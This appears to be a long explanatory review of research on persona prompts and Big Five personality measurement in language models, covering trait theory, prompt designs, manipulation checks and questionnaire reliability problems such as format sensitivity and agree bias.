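# Whether persona prompts control the traits a language model expresses or reveal traits it already has

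## What a trait is, what a persona prompt does, and the claims to keep apart

A persona prompt is an instruction, usually at the start of a conversation, that tells a language model what character or traits to adopt. Developers use them to give chatbots a consistent manner, and researchers use them to have models stand in for human survey respondents. Researchers measure the effect with questionnaires from personality psychology, but they disagree about what the scores mean. Some think the prompt controls which traits the model expresses and the model adds little of its own, while others think the model already has traits that careful measurement can reveal.

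In a typical experiment, a researcher tells the model in the prompt that it is a tense, anxious person who worries a great deal, then gives it a standard personality questionnaire one item at a time. The model rates an item about worrying often as "very accurate" and an item about being relaxed most of the time as "very inaccurate", and its total score resembles a highly anxious person's. Few people dispute this result. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that trait descriptions in a prompt reliably shift a model's questionnaire scores in the intended direction. The same effect appears in conversation. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), Nagao, Terao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn dialogues and had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate the personality it expressed. An instruction to be highly neurotic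 raised the neuroticism rating well above that of a baseline whose prompt named no trait.

The model can therefore at least produce an anxious person's answers on request. A good actor can do the same, and nobody would infer from the performance that the actor is anxious or has no temperament. To conclude more about the model, we need to know what psychologists mean by a trait and how a prompt acts on a model.

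### The Big Five and neuroticism

Most of these experiments use the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers derived them from the words people use to describe personality. The lexical hypothesis holds that people coin words for whatever matters in human life, so the most important traits should have many words in many languages. In the 1930s Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert catalogued almost 18,000 English words for personality. Allport cut the list to about 4,500, and Raymond Cattell chose 35 traits from it. In 1949 Donald Fiske took 22 of Cattell's traits and analysed how people rated themselves and how peers and psychologists rated them. He used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, and found five groups. *The Essential-Trait Approach*, a chapter of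 David Funder's personality textbook from W. W. Norton, recounts how other researchers have repeatedly found the same five with different word lists and different people.

Neuroticism is the tendency toward worry, emotional instability and negative feeling. Psychologists call its low end emotional stability. Like the other four traits, it has several parts, which one common scheme lists as anxiety, hostility, depression, self-consciousness, impulsiveness and vulnerability to stress. A prompt that asks only for an anxious character names one of these six. If the hostility and impulsiveness scores also rise, the rise comes from associations the model learned in training.

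The five dimensions also overlap. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability tend to go together, and some psychologists argue for a single general factor that combines the socially desirable end of every trait. This matters for models because one that picked the more flattering answer to each item would score as calm, diligent and friendly even if none of those traits influenced its answers. *Beyond Persona Prompting* reports this kind of skew once models infer that they are taking a personality test.

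Psychologists care about a person's neuroticism score because it correlates with differences outside the questionnaire. *Individual differences in emotional reactivity*, a systematic review, links a high score to more negative feeling in everyday life, less positive feeling and stronger reactions to stress, based partly on daily diaries. W. W. Norton's chapter also links it to trouble in family relationships and dissatisfaction at work.

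### What psychologists ask of a trait

A trait is a lasting tendency that shows across many situations and helps to predict behaviour. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* defines traits as a person's typical ways of thinking, feeling and acting that stay much the same over time and across relevant situations. *The Person-Situation Debate*, another chapter of Funder's W. W. Norton textbook, adds a third requirement by making prediction of behaviour the definitive test of a trait's usefulness.

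Researchers usually judge a trait's stability by whether the people who score highest now still score near the top years later. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, found that broad dimensions are more stable by this measure than narrow facets. Evidence that traits predict life outcomes has also held up. *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* retested 78 published links between the Big Five and life outcomes, in samples with a median size of 1,504. Of these attempts, 87% gave a significant result in the expected direction, with effects typically 77% as strong as the originals.

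Consistency across situations has caused the most dispute. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that questionnaire scores correlated with behaviour measured by other means at only about .20 to .30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. He mockingly called this figure the "personality coefficient", and Richard Nisbett later raised its upper limit to .40. Situationists, who hold that circumstances drive behaviour, concluded that broad traits explain very little.

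Funder replied by asking what a correlation of .40 is small compared with. A correlation of that size allows a correct yes-or-no prediction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Funder and Daniel Ozer also took classic experiments on the power of the situation, including Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, and converted the results into correlations, which were also about .40 or less. People can also be consistent relative to one another without acting the same way everywhere, which W. W. Norton's chapter calls relative consistency. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest at the party will probably be the most talkative person in the queue.

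*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) argues that both sides were right about different things. It draws on studies in which people rated their own behaviour several times a day for some weeks. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from each other, but each person's average for one week correlated with their average for another at around .9. Fleeson is more pessimistic than Funder about predicting behaviour from one situation to another, and reads correlations of .3 to .4 as meaning that the most talkative guest at a party will probably not be the most talkative person in a seminar.

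The arithmetic of averaging reconciles these findings. Let ρ be the share of all the variation in momentary behaviour that lies between people, with the rest lying within them. If the momentary ups and downs are independent of one another, the averages of *n* reports from two separate weeks correlate at

*r* = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports estimates of ρ for Big Five behaviour from .18 to .33. With ρ at .25 and thirty reports a week, *r* is .91. So a tendency that accounts for only a quarter of the variation from moment to moment is highly repeatable when averaged over enough moments. A language model's own tendency could likewise be repeatable while accounting for only a small share of the spread in its scores, as long as that share is above zero. A large prompt effect doesn't show whether the share is above zero.

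Interactionists hold that people differ chiefly in how they react to particular situations, so that one person is withdrawn at work and sociable at home while another is the reverse. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) starts from Kurt Lewin's formula *B* = *f*(*P*, *S*), which makes behaviour a function of the person and the situation. Funder warns against using the formula to settle which of the two is stronger, since a larger effect of one does not imply a smaller effect of the other. He is also cautious about individual if-then patterns of reaction to situations, citing an analysis in which their stability was only about .30, compared with around .80 for general dispositions.

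### How weights and prompt produce an output

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with text prediction. The network receives a passage split into short units called tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many billions of these adjustments, on novels, forum threads, letters and manuals, the model can continue a text as a nervous writer or a calm one would.

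Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it further on example conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. People or other models then score its answers, and more training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training favours some ways of speaking over others, so it is a plausible source of any default profile, meaning the traits a model shows when the prompt specifies no persona.

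When someone uses the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed. The software joins several pieces of text into one sequence: a system prompt, which is a block of instructions that the developer or researcher places ahead of the conversation, then the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. A persona prompt usually sits in the system prompt. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software draws one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. If *c* stands for all the text so far, θ for the weights, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

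*p*(*y* | *c*, θ) = *p*(*y*₁ | *c*, θ) × *p*(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁, θ) × …

Every factor depends on both *c* and θ. The sentence "you are an anxious person" affects the output only through weights that training has shaped to respond to such sentences, and two models may respond to it by different amounts. Deleting the persona still leaves the questionnaire item, the answer format and any standing instructions from the provider in the prompt.

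The formula looks like Lewin's, with the weights as the person and the prompt as the situation. Not all researchers divide person from situation this way. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) do in *From Representations to Behaviors*, where they look for the person in patterns of internal activity that go with a trait and treat the persona prompt as imposed from outside. Nagao and colleagues instead treat the trait written into the prompt as the disposition, and the role and speaking style that the prompt also assigns as the situation. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, also wrote the traits into the prompt, then compared the agents' behavior across four settings. High-trait and low-trait agents differed more in small talk and a joint decision task than in a refund dispute and in comforting someone. Han, Kwon and Gratch suggest that this is the kind of flexibility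 Fleeson described in humans.

Much of the dispute over persona prompts comes from this difference in what researchers count as disposition. If a persona prompt changes the scores a lot, a researcher who counts the persona as the disposition will find that personality outweighs circumstance, while one who counts it as part of the circumstances will find the opposite from the same data.

### Four claims

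It is safer to leave the words "person" and "situation" aside and ask which of the following an experiment supports.

1. The prompt changes trait expression, the degree to which an output shows a trait, whatever the cause.
2. The model has a repeatable default profile.
3. That default persists under other personas, so that a model which is calmer than another without a persona is still calmer when both play the same character.
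4. The default predicts behaviour, meaning what the model chooses or does in tasks that do not ask it to describe itself.

To test whether a persona prompt changes the traits a model expresses, researchers can ask the same model the same questions with the trait sentence present, absent or reversed. The evidence that the prompt changes expression is strong. Nagao and colleagues compared dialogues with and without a neuroticism instruction across three roles, and the instruction accounted for about 93% of the variance in neuroticism ratings. All 120 dialogues came from GPT-5.2, so differences between models could not account for any of the variance, and the 93% figure does not mean that the model contributes almost nothing. Half of the dialogues had no trait in the prompt. Nagao and colleagues take the scores of those dialogues to reflect the model's default, and a large shift away from that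 default is not evidence that it was arbitrary.

Testing whether a model's default profile is repeatable requires measuring it several times without a persona. Retesting a person after five years is a demanding test, but if a model's weights and settings have not changed, the same prompt gives the same probabilities every time, so rerunning it measures only the randomness of sampling. A demanding test for a model varies the wording, answer order and setting. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three small open models with ten sets of prompts and found similar average scores whether the variants altered the questions or a role-play framing, though scores for traits with low averages, such as neuroticism, varied more. *Beyond Persona Prompting*, however, cites work in which rewordings with the same meaning, and answer options in a different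 order, shifted the scores significantly. The setting matters too. With no trait in the prompt, the agent in the dialogues of Nagao and colleagues came across as more conscientious when it played a salesperson or a customer than in free chat, and as more open in free chat. Anyone who reports a default profile should therefore name the setting in which it was measured.

Even a repeatable default score may not carry over once a model is given a persona. Suppose model A always scores 2.2 for neuroticism on a five-point scale and model B always scores 1.6. Told to be highly neurotic, both might score 4.8, or B might score higher than A. To find out whether models keep their order, which is Funder's relative consistency applied to machines, a researcher has to test several models with each of several personas. If the gap between A and B stays the same under every persona, the effects of the model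 and the persona add. If the order changes, a model's score without a persona is a poor guide to its score with one. Extreme personas are poorly suited to this test because two models near the top of the scale have no room left to differ. A mild persona, or one that gives the model an occupation without mentioning neuroticism, is more informative.

Testing whether a trait score predicts behaviour requires measuring the behaviour itself, rather than giving another questionnaire. Funder complains that many studies of "behaviour" in people only collected check marks on a page. A model's consistently low score for worry could likewise reflect how post-training taught it to describe itself, and not predict whether it gives up early or takes a risk in a task. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that persona prompts can change a model's self-description with only a weak corresponding change in its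 behaviour in concrete situations. This shows that the two measures can differ, but the evidence concerns traits assigned by a prompt, so it leaves open how well a model's default self-description predicts its behaviour.

The direct test correlates many models' default questionnaire scores with the same models' choices on a task, with no persona in either measurement. It needs many models because three can be ranked in only six ways, so the questionnaire and task rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in six. The correlation need not be high. Psychologists accept human traits that correlate at .20 to .40 with single measures of behaviour, and it would be unreasonable to require a higher correlation for a model's traits.

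## Writing a trait into a prompt and checking that it took effect

To study how a neurotic persona affects a model, researchers have to write one, then check that it raised neuroticism and did not just change the output in some other way. Psychologists call this a manipulation check. If they show people a sad film to test whether sadness makes them cautious, they also measure how sad the film made them. With persona prompts, the check is usually a personality questionnaire, but a prompt can resemble the questionnaire so closely that the check proves little.

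In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) tested BERT and GPT-2, two older models that complete text and were not trained to follow instructions. Since they could not instruct these models to adopt a trait, they put a context sentence in front of each questionnaire item. The context sentence was itself a questionnaire item containing one of five adverbs, from "I never get stressed out easily" to "I always get stressed out easily". The model then completed each of the ten items for that trait with one of the same adverbs. Caron and Srivastava gave every context sentence an expected effect between −2 and +2. The correlation between the expected effect and the actual change in the trait score was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2.

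One of the ten items was always identical to the context sentence, so a model could raise the correlation by repeating the adverb it had just read. When Caron and Srivastava replaced the answer to that item with the model's answer without context, the mean correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.40. These figures are not strictly comparable with the uncorrected ones, because the correction also removes a source of variation. The correction covers only the identical item, so a model could still raise the correlation by carrying "always" over from an item about stress to an item about worry.

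### Five ways to write the persona

With models that follow instructions, researchers can state the persona outright. The label in this table is a standard template, and the other prompts illustrate each form.

| Form | Sample prompt for high neuroticism |
|---|---|
| Label | You are a neurotic person. |
| Graded adjectives | I'm very tense, very nervous, very irritable, very self-conscious, very discontented and very emotionally unstable. |
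| Generated description | You go over small mistakes for days. When a friend is slow to reply, you assume you have caused offence, and a change of plan can ruin your morning. |
| Numeric level | Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety, anger and low mood. People with a lot of it get upset easily and recover slowly. Your neuroticism is 9 out of 10. Each of your other four traits is 5 out of 10. |
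| Optimised profile | You are an insurance clerk who checks every form three times and still lies awake over it. You value safety, avoid new places and hear criticism in neutral remarks. |

A trait label such as "neurotic" is short, easy to reproduce and free of details that the experimenter did not intend. It also leaves the meaning of the word entirely to the model. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, tried one label for each Big Five trait on GPT-3.5 and scored its answers to a 120-item questionnaire from 1 to 5. Four labels raised the score for the trait they named, but the neurotic label lowered the neuroticism score to 2.83, from 3.12 with no persona. Labels have worked better on some later models. Kao and Volkova (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, prompted six models with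 "You have High Neuroticism" and got neuroticism scores from 3.86 to 4.98.

Decades of research have shown which trait each adjective marks in people, and an experimenter can adjust the trait's strength with a qualifier such as "a bit" or "extremely". *SAC* (2025) extends this approach beyond the Big Five and offers a way to control the intensity of sixteen narrower traits.

Generated descriptions draw on what the model has learned about people. Jiang and colleagues' version, Personality Prompting (P²), replaces the trait label with keywords from psychological research, such as anxious, tense and touchy for neuroticism. For the low end of a trait, a model supplies antonyms. The target model then writes a short portrait of someone with those characteristics, which becomes the persona prompt. With P², GPT-3.5's neuroticism score rose to 3.75. Jiang and colleagues also had people compare short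 essays written with and without the persona, on situations such as a friend taking unusually long to answer a personal email. The judgments matched the intended direction 68% of the time for raised neuroticism and 74% for lowered neuroticism, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting each model write its own portrait makes models harder to compare, because they do not receive the same prompt. Using a single fixed portrait avoids this problem.

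Numeric levels let an experimenter set all five traits at once and vary one while holding the rest constant. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) introduces Big5-Scaler, a method that combines a definition of each trait, a description of typical behaviour and a number. In one test, Cho and Cheong raised the target trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten and kept the other four at 50. Across three open models, three prompt styles and two questionnaires, the correlation between assigned and measured neuroticism ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. The prompts controlled openness much less reliably, and one correlation was negative with the shortest prompt on LLaMA3-8B. Models generally reproduced the assigned values better on scales that ran to 10 than on scales that ran to 100.

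A model's measured trait scores can correlate highly with the scores in its prompt and still be inaccurate. When Cho and Cheong gave models the trait scores of 17 graduate students, the typical error was about 1.8, hardly better than the roughly 2.0 they expected from random scores.

An experimenter can search for an effective profile instead of guessing at the wording. In *Profile-LLM*, Dai, Shie and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a model write candidate profiles, including career, values and hobbies, and scored how strongly each one brought out the trait in another copy. The first copy then received the best profiles with their scores and wrote new ones. For neuroticism, they ran 25 rounds of eight profiles each. The method gives strong effects, and stopping early can give weaker ones for some traits. But the search keeps anything that raises the score, including details of job or habits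 that have little to do with the trait, so an experimenter should read the highest-scoring profile before calling it a neuroticism prompt.

Researchers can also build trait scores into the network itself, as in *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), but a prompt needs no access to the weights and is easy to remove.

### How closely requested and measured levels agree

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) reports the fullest test of the adjective method. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

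They began with 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families and tested whether questionnaire scores were meaningful for these models. One criterion was Cronbach's α, which is close to 1 when answers to the items on a scale rise and fall together. For neuroticism, α was 0.00 in Llama 2 70B, a base model trained only to predict text, and 0.92 in the chat version of the same size. The other base models also gave unreliable answers, so the persona experiments used twelve models, all instruction-tuned.

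The adjectives came from a list of 70 that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had compiled to mark the Big Five. Serapio-García and colleagues matched them to the 30 narrower facets of the IPIP-NEO, a public questionnaire with 300 items, and a psychometrician wrote more words where a facet had none. The final list has 104 adjectives in 52 opposed pairs. Ten pairs concern neuroticism:

- relaxed and tense, at ease and nervous, easygoing and anxious
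- calm and angry, patient and irritable
- happy and depressed
- unselfconscious and self-conscious
- level-headed and impulsive
- contented and discontented, emotionally stable and emotionally unstable

Qualifiers turn each pair of adjectives into nine levels. For the first pair, the levels are extremely relaxed, very relaxed, relaxed, a bit relaxed, neither relaxed nor tense, a bit tense, tense, very tense and extremely tense. Each prompt applied the same qualifier to every adjective for the target trait and added one of 50 short biographies with remarks such as "I like to remodel homes". Five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies make 2,250 prompts. Each model answered 300 items per prompt, for a total of 675,000 answers. Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. They took the option with the highest probability as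 the model's answer, rather than having the model write one.

They compared requested and measured levels using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when a higher request always goes with a higher score. Averaged over the five traits, ρ was at least 0.80 in eleven of the twelve models. The table shows median neuroticism scores, on the 1-to-5 scale, for seven of the models. The last column comes from a second experiment in which every prompt set all five traits to an extreme.

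| Model | ρ | Score at lowest level | Score at highest level | Shift | Shift with all five traits set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.94 | 1.62 | 3.66 | 2.04 | 0.63 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 1.15 | 4.77 | 3.62 | 2.45 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.72 | 2.97 | 3.50 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 1.45 | 4.46 | 3.01 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.81 | 1.84 | 3.74 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
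| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 1.52 | 4.33 | 2.81 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 1.27 | 4.60 | 3.33 | 2.24 |

The correlation alone is a poor measure of control because it depends only on the order of the scores. Llama 2-Chat 7B has a fairly high correlation of 0.72, although its score stays close to the middle of the scale. A model whose score rose with each of the nine levels, but only from 2.9 to 3.1 overall, would have a ρ of 1. The difference in score between the lowest and highest levels shows how much the persona changed the model's answers. Neither measure shows whether "a bit tense" produces a mildly anxious character, because the nine levels have an order but no agreed score for each.

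Shifts were smaller when the prompt set all five traits. Serapio-García and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of following a more complicated description, and larger models did perform better. But the adjectives may also be part of the reason. "Cheerful" marks extraversion on their list and "depressed" marks neuroticism, so a prompt that sets both traits extremely high describes someone who is extremely cheerful and extremely depressed, and a person would also struggle to answer consistently as that character.

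To check the personas outside the questionnaire, the experimenters had the largest model of each family, plus GPT-4o, write social media updates from the same 2,250 descriptions. Software trained on real people's posts then estimated the writer's personality. For neuroticism, the correlation between requested level and estimated level was between 0.72 and 0.77 in the four models. Questionnaire scores and text estimates correlated at 0.67 on average over all traits, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This comparison makes the models look better than they should, because the experimenters spread the personas evenly from one extreme to the other, whereas most people are somewhere in the middle, and a wider spread raises a correlation even if the underlying link is no stronger.

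In a St John's College, Cambridge news release about the journal version, Serapio-García says that models reliably change "how they mimic personality". The results support that description, but the same adjectives might not work on other models. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses the 104 adjectives in safety tests on different models, and gives each model the IPIP-NEO again to check that the personas took effect.

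### What to compare the persona with

A run with no persona gives the model's starting scores. Kao and Volkova left it out, so their scores show how far apart the high and low personas are but not which of them moved the model. A persona with a biography but no trait words is also a useful baseline. In the label experiment of Jiang and colleagues, GPT-3.5's neuroticism score was between 1.42 and 1.67 when the label was open, conscientious, extraversive or agreeable. The label "neurotic" raised the score by more than a point compared with those labels but lowered it compared with no persona. The other four labels are all flattering, so they are not neutral comparisons, but the example shows that whether a prompt seems to have worked can depend on the baseline.

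Testing prompts for both high and low levels of a trait shows whether they push scores in the same direction regardless of what they say. It also exposes limits on individual traits that an average over traits would hide. With Kao and Volkova's prompts for low trait levels, Claude 3 Haiku still scored above the middle of the scale for agreeableness (3.39) and openness (3.83). Its neuroticism score was 2.07 with the low prompt and 3.86 with the high prompt. Prompts for intermediate levels show whether scores change gradually with the requested level or jump from one extreme to the other.

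Paraphrasing a persona prompt shows how much its effect depends on the exact wording. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 reword their neuroticism portrait five times. The original had scored 3.75 on GPT-3.5, and the rewordings scored from 3.92 to 4.50. The gap between the weakest and strongest wording was 0.75, larger than the 0.63 by which the original exceeded the no-persona score. A researcher who tested only the original would have underestimated how neurotic GPT-3.5 could sound. The same researcher would have overestimated the effect of the openness portrait, which scored 4.54 in its original wording but only 3.67 in one paraphrase, barely above the 3.50 for no persona.

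The questionnaire should cover all five traits even if the prompt mentions only one. The neurotic label cut GPT-3.5's extraversion score from 4.00 to 2.92, a far bigger change than it made to neuroticism. Serapio-García and colleagues found that traits the prompt didn't target mostly changed little, with conscientiousness and neuroticism the least stable. A faithful imitation of people would produce some spillover, because the traits are correlated in people. Spillover becomes a problem when the experimenter wants to attribute a change in the model's decisions to neuroticism, because a drop in extraversion could also have caused it.

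### When the check misleads

The most serious problem, which Caron and Srivastava noticed, is that the prompt and the questionnaire often share vocabulary. For example, "relaxed" is one of the 104 prompt adjectives, and "Am relaxed most of the time" is a standard questionnaire item. The adjective list was also expanded to cover the facets of the questionnaire used as the check. Using free text does not completely remove the problem. "Depressed" and "nervous" were among the most common words in Flan-PaLM 540B's updates when it was prompted to be extremely neurotic, and both words were in the prompt.

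Dai and colleagues show most clearly how much the choice of test can matter. They gave LLaMA 3.1 8B the P² portrait for neuroticism and administered two tests. On the questionnaire, its score rose from 2.76 to 4.32. The other test describes everyday situations and offers four possible responses, two typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it. The share of situations in which the model chose a high response to both the original and a reworded version rose only from 16% to 25%. Dai and colleagues' own optimised profile reached 87%, but they had used other items from the same test to search for it, which gave it an advantage. An experimenter who checks a persona only with statements like "I worry a lot" may be measuring how well the model matches synonyms.

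With Kao and Volkova's label for high neuroticism, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Gemma 2 scored 4.97 or 4.98, so nearly every answer was the most extreme option. This ceiling effect can be mistaken for success, but such scores cannot show whether a stronger prompt would add anything. Less extreme averages can hide contradictions between items. Claude 3 Haiku's average of 3.86 suggests moderate neuroticism, but in 93% of runs it gave a neutral or calm answer to the item about being relaxed.

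A prompt meant to raise a trait sometimes lowers its score. Cho and Cheong tried six kinds of prompt on Alpaca 7B, including the label, P² and three versions of their own method, and all six left neuroticism below the no-persona score of 3.01. They suspect that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. That explanation is doubtful for Alpaca, because Jiang and colleagues describe its post-training as 52,000 examples of following instructions. Jiang and colleagues had also found that P² raised Alpaca's neuroticism score, from 2.75 to 3.46. They used a 120-item version of the questionnaire, while Cho and Cheong used a 1,000-item version, and scores are unstable enough that changing the items can matter.

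If a model refuses to answer a personality questionnaire, there is no score to show whether the prompted trait took effect. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite one persona for each Big Five trait, then a ten-item questionnaire. Claude completed it with no persona and with four of the trait personas. With the high-neuroticism persona, it declined and explained that an AI does not have human personality traits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona amplified Claude's trained habit of denying that it has human attributes.

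A simpler explanation may lie in the prompt, which describes someone "cautious and risk-aware" who hedges when uncertain. Such a character might well hesitate to claim a personality. Nova Lite did answer, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.0 to 1.0, so the check did not confirm in either model that the prompt had induced neuroticism. Nova Lite still went along with false claims more often, in 45% of cases, up from 30%, though with only 20 cases per condition that is a difference of three. If the change is real, it is an effect of instructions to be careful and shouldn't be attributed to neuroticism.

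Researchers should treat a refusal as missing data and report the refusal rate for every condition. Scoring a refusal as 1 would record the model as very calm when it had not answered, and dropping refusals without reporting them would leave only the runs in which the model did not resist the persona. The method of Serapio-García and colleagues cannot detect refusals, because it ranks the answer options and so produces a score even for a model that would have declined if allowed to write freely.

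### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to raise and lower neuroticism in one model before studying its decisions. Five of the nine adjective levels are enough: extremely relaxed, relaxed, neither relaxed nor tense, tense, and extremely tense. The researcher grades the other neuroticism adjectives the same way and treats the five levels as requested scores of 1 to 5. A second version of the prompts expresses the same levels through reactions to a late reply, a mistake at work and a cancelled plan, without using any of the adjectives or the questionnaire's phrases.

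The researcher pairs each combination of level and wording with 20 short biographies, which makes 200 prompts, then adds the 20 biographies with no trait and 20 runs with no persona. In each of these 240 cases, the model answers a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, one item per conversation, for a total of 12,000 answers. **All the numbers in this table are illustrative.** The extraversion scores and refusal rates are averages over the two wordings.

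| Condition | Requested neuroticism | Obtained, adjectives | Obtained, reactions | Extraversion | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | none | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0% |
| Biography only | none | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 0% |
| Extremely low | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 0% |
| Low | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0% |
| Middle | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0% |
| High | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1% |
| Extremely high | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 6% |

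The average scores follow the intended order of the five levels with both wordings, giving a rank correlation of 1 for each. The shift from lowest to highest is 3.7 points with adjectives and 2.7 with reactions. The extra point could come from vocabulary the adjectives share with the questionnaire, or the reactions might describe a milder person. Having people rate both sets of descriptions for intensity, without seeing any model output, could help decide between these explanations. Until then, the reactions are the safer choice because their effect cannot come from repeating the questionnaire's words.

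The biography-only row is the right baseline. Its neuroticism score is 2.3, and the reactions raise that by 1.9 points but lower it by only 0.8, which is unsurprising for a model that starts near the calm end. At the extremely high level, the adjectives push the score almost to the top of the scale and the model begins to refuse, so the researcher would do better to run the main experiment with the low, middle and high levels.

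In a straight-line fit across the five levels, extraversion falls by 0.41 points for each point of neuroticism requested, while neuroticism, averaged over the wordings, rises by 0.86. If the high persona later makes more timid choices, either trait could be responsible. Adding a persona that is quiet and reserved but no more anxious than the baseline would help separate the two. The same questionnaire should first confirm that this persona lowers extraversion and leaves neuroticism unchanged.

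## Checking that the score measures the trait and not the wording

A questionnaire score can confirm that a persona took effect only if it is reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives much the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and a valid one reflects what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists spent decades establishing both for human respondents, but their results don't automatically carry over to language models.

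### One item, asked of a person and of a model

"Worries a lot" is one of eight neuroticism items in the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire. The item is reliable if people give about the same answer a week later, and if those who agree with it also tend to agree with related items such as "Gets nervous easily". It is valid if people who rate it 4 out of 5 worry more than people who rate it 2, which we could check by reading their diaries or asking their friends. Someone who answers 4 to every item gives reliable answers, but those answers don't measure how much that person worries.

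A model's scores can also be reliable without being valid. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients from published cases and filled in an eating disorder questionnaire. For 30% of the item-condition combinations, the score was identical in all 50 runs, yet the models' scores were higher than the published ones.

A psychologist can reword an item and give it to the same person, but a model's prompt contains both the question and the description of who is answering. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a single message that tells the model to answer as someone "positive in neuroticism" and then presents the statement to rate. If a new wording changes the score, we can't tell from the score alone whether the item now measures something slightly different or the prompt has produced a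 slightly different character.

### How format, agreement and flattery distort scores

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, took prompts from three earlier studies and gave them all to the same four models. One prompt offered lettered options, another offered numbered options, and the other asked for a rating from 1 for "agree" to 5 for "disagree". Gupta and colleagues also tried each prompt with the options or scale reversed. None of the prompts assigned a persona. These are the neuroticism scores:

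| Model | Letters | Letters, reversed | Numbers | Numbers, reversed | Rating | Rating, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.27 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 3.75 | 2.52 | 3.55 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.15 | 4.22 | 2.95 | 3.14 | 3.95 | 3.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.80 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 3.55 | 4.64 | 3.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.83 | 2.58 | 2.80 | 3.12 | 2.43 | 4.55 |

Across all five traits, 29 of 30 comparisons between prompts were statistically significant for ChatGPT, as were 19 to 26 for the Llama models. The ranking of the models also depended on the prompt. ChatGPT scored as the most neurotic of the four with lettered options but the second least neurotic with the rating prompt. With the letters reversed, all five of ChatGPT's trait scores were between 3.93 and 4.05, as if it had picked the same option for nearly every statement.

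Gupta and colleagues also objected to how Serapio-García and colleagues had established that questionnaire scores were reliable. To get enough variation for the statistics, Serapio-García's team had each model answer under 1,250 combinations of biography and instructions. Gupta's team compares this to validating a test on one person pretending to be many people. The objection is strong against claims about a model's own traits, but it matters less when a researcher wants to know whether a persona prompt works, because the test should then measure the performance.

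Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, looked at whether models contradict themselves. Suppose a model rates "Worries a lot" 4 and "Is relaxed, handles stress well" also 4. Scoring flips the second answer to 2, because agreement with it indicates low neuroticism, and the average is 3. The model seems moderately neurotic when it has only agreed twice. Sühr and colleagues measured this tendency, which they call agree bias, as

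*a* = (mean score on normal items) − (mean score on reversed items, after flipping).

In the example, *a* is 4 − 2 = 2. The average *a* was close to zero among about a million people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of the people.

A general tendency to agree can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. If all the items on a scale are worded in the same direction, this tendency raises or lowers the answers together, which increases Cronbach's α. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites this bias as a reason to distrust α in models.

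The broader argument of Sühr and colleagues concerns measurement invariance, the requirement that a test work the same way in every group that takes it. If *x* stands for the answers, *w* for the level of the trait and *v* for the group, invariance requires

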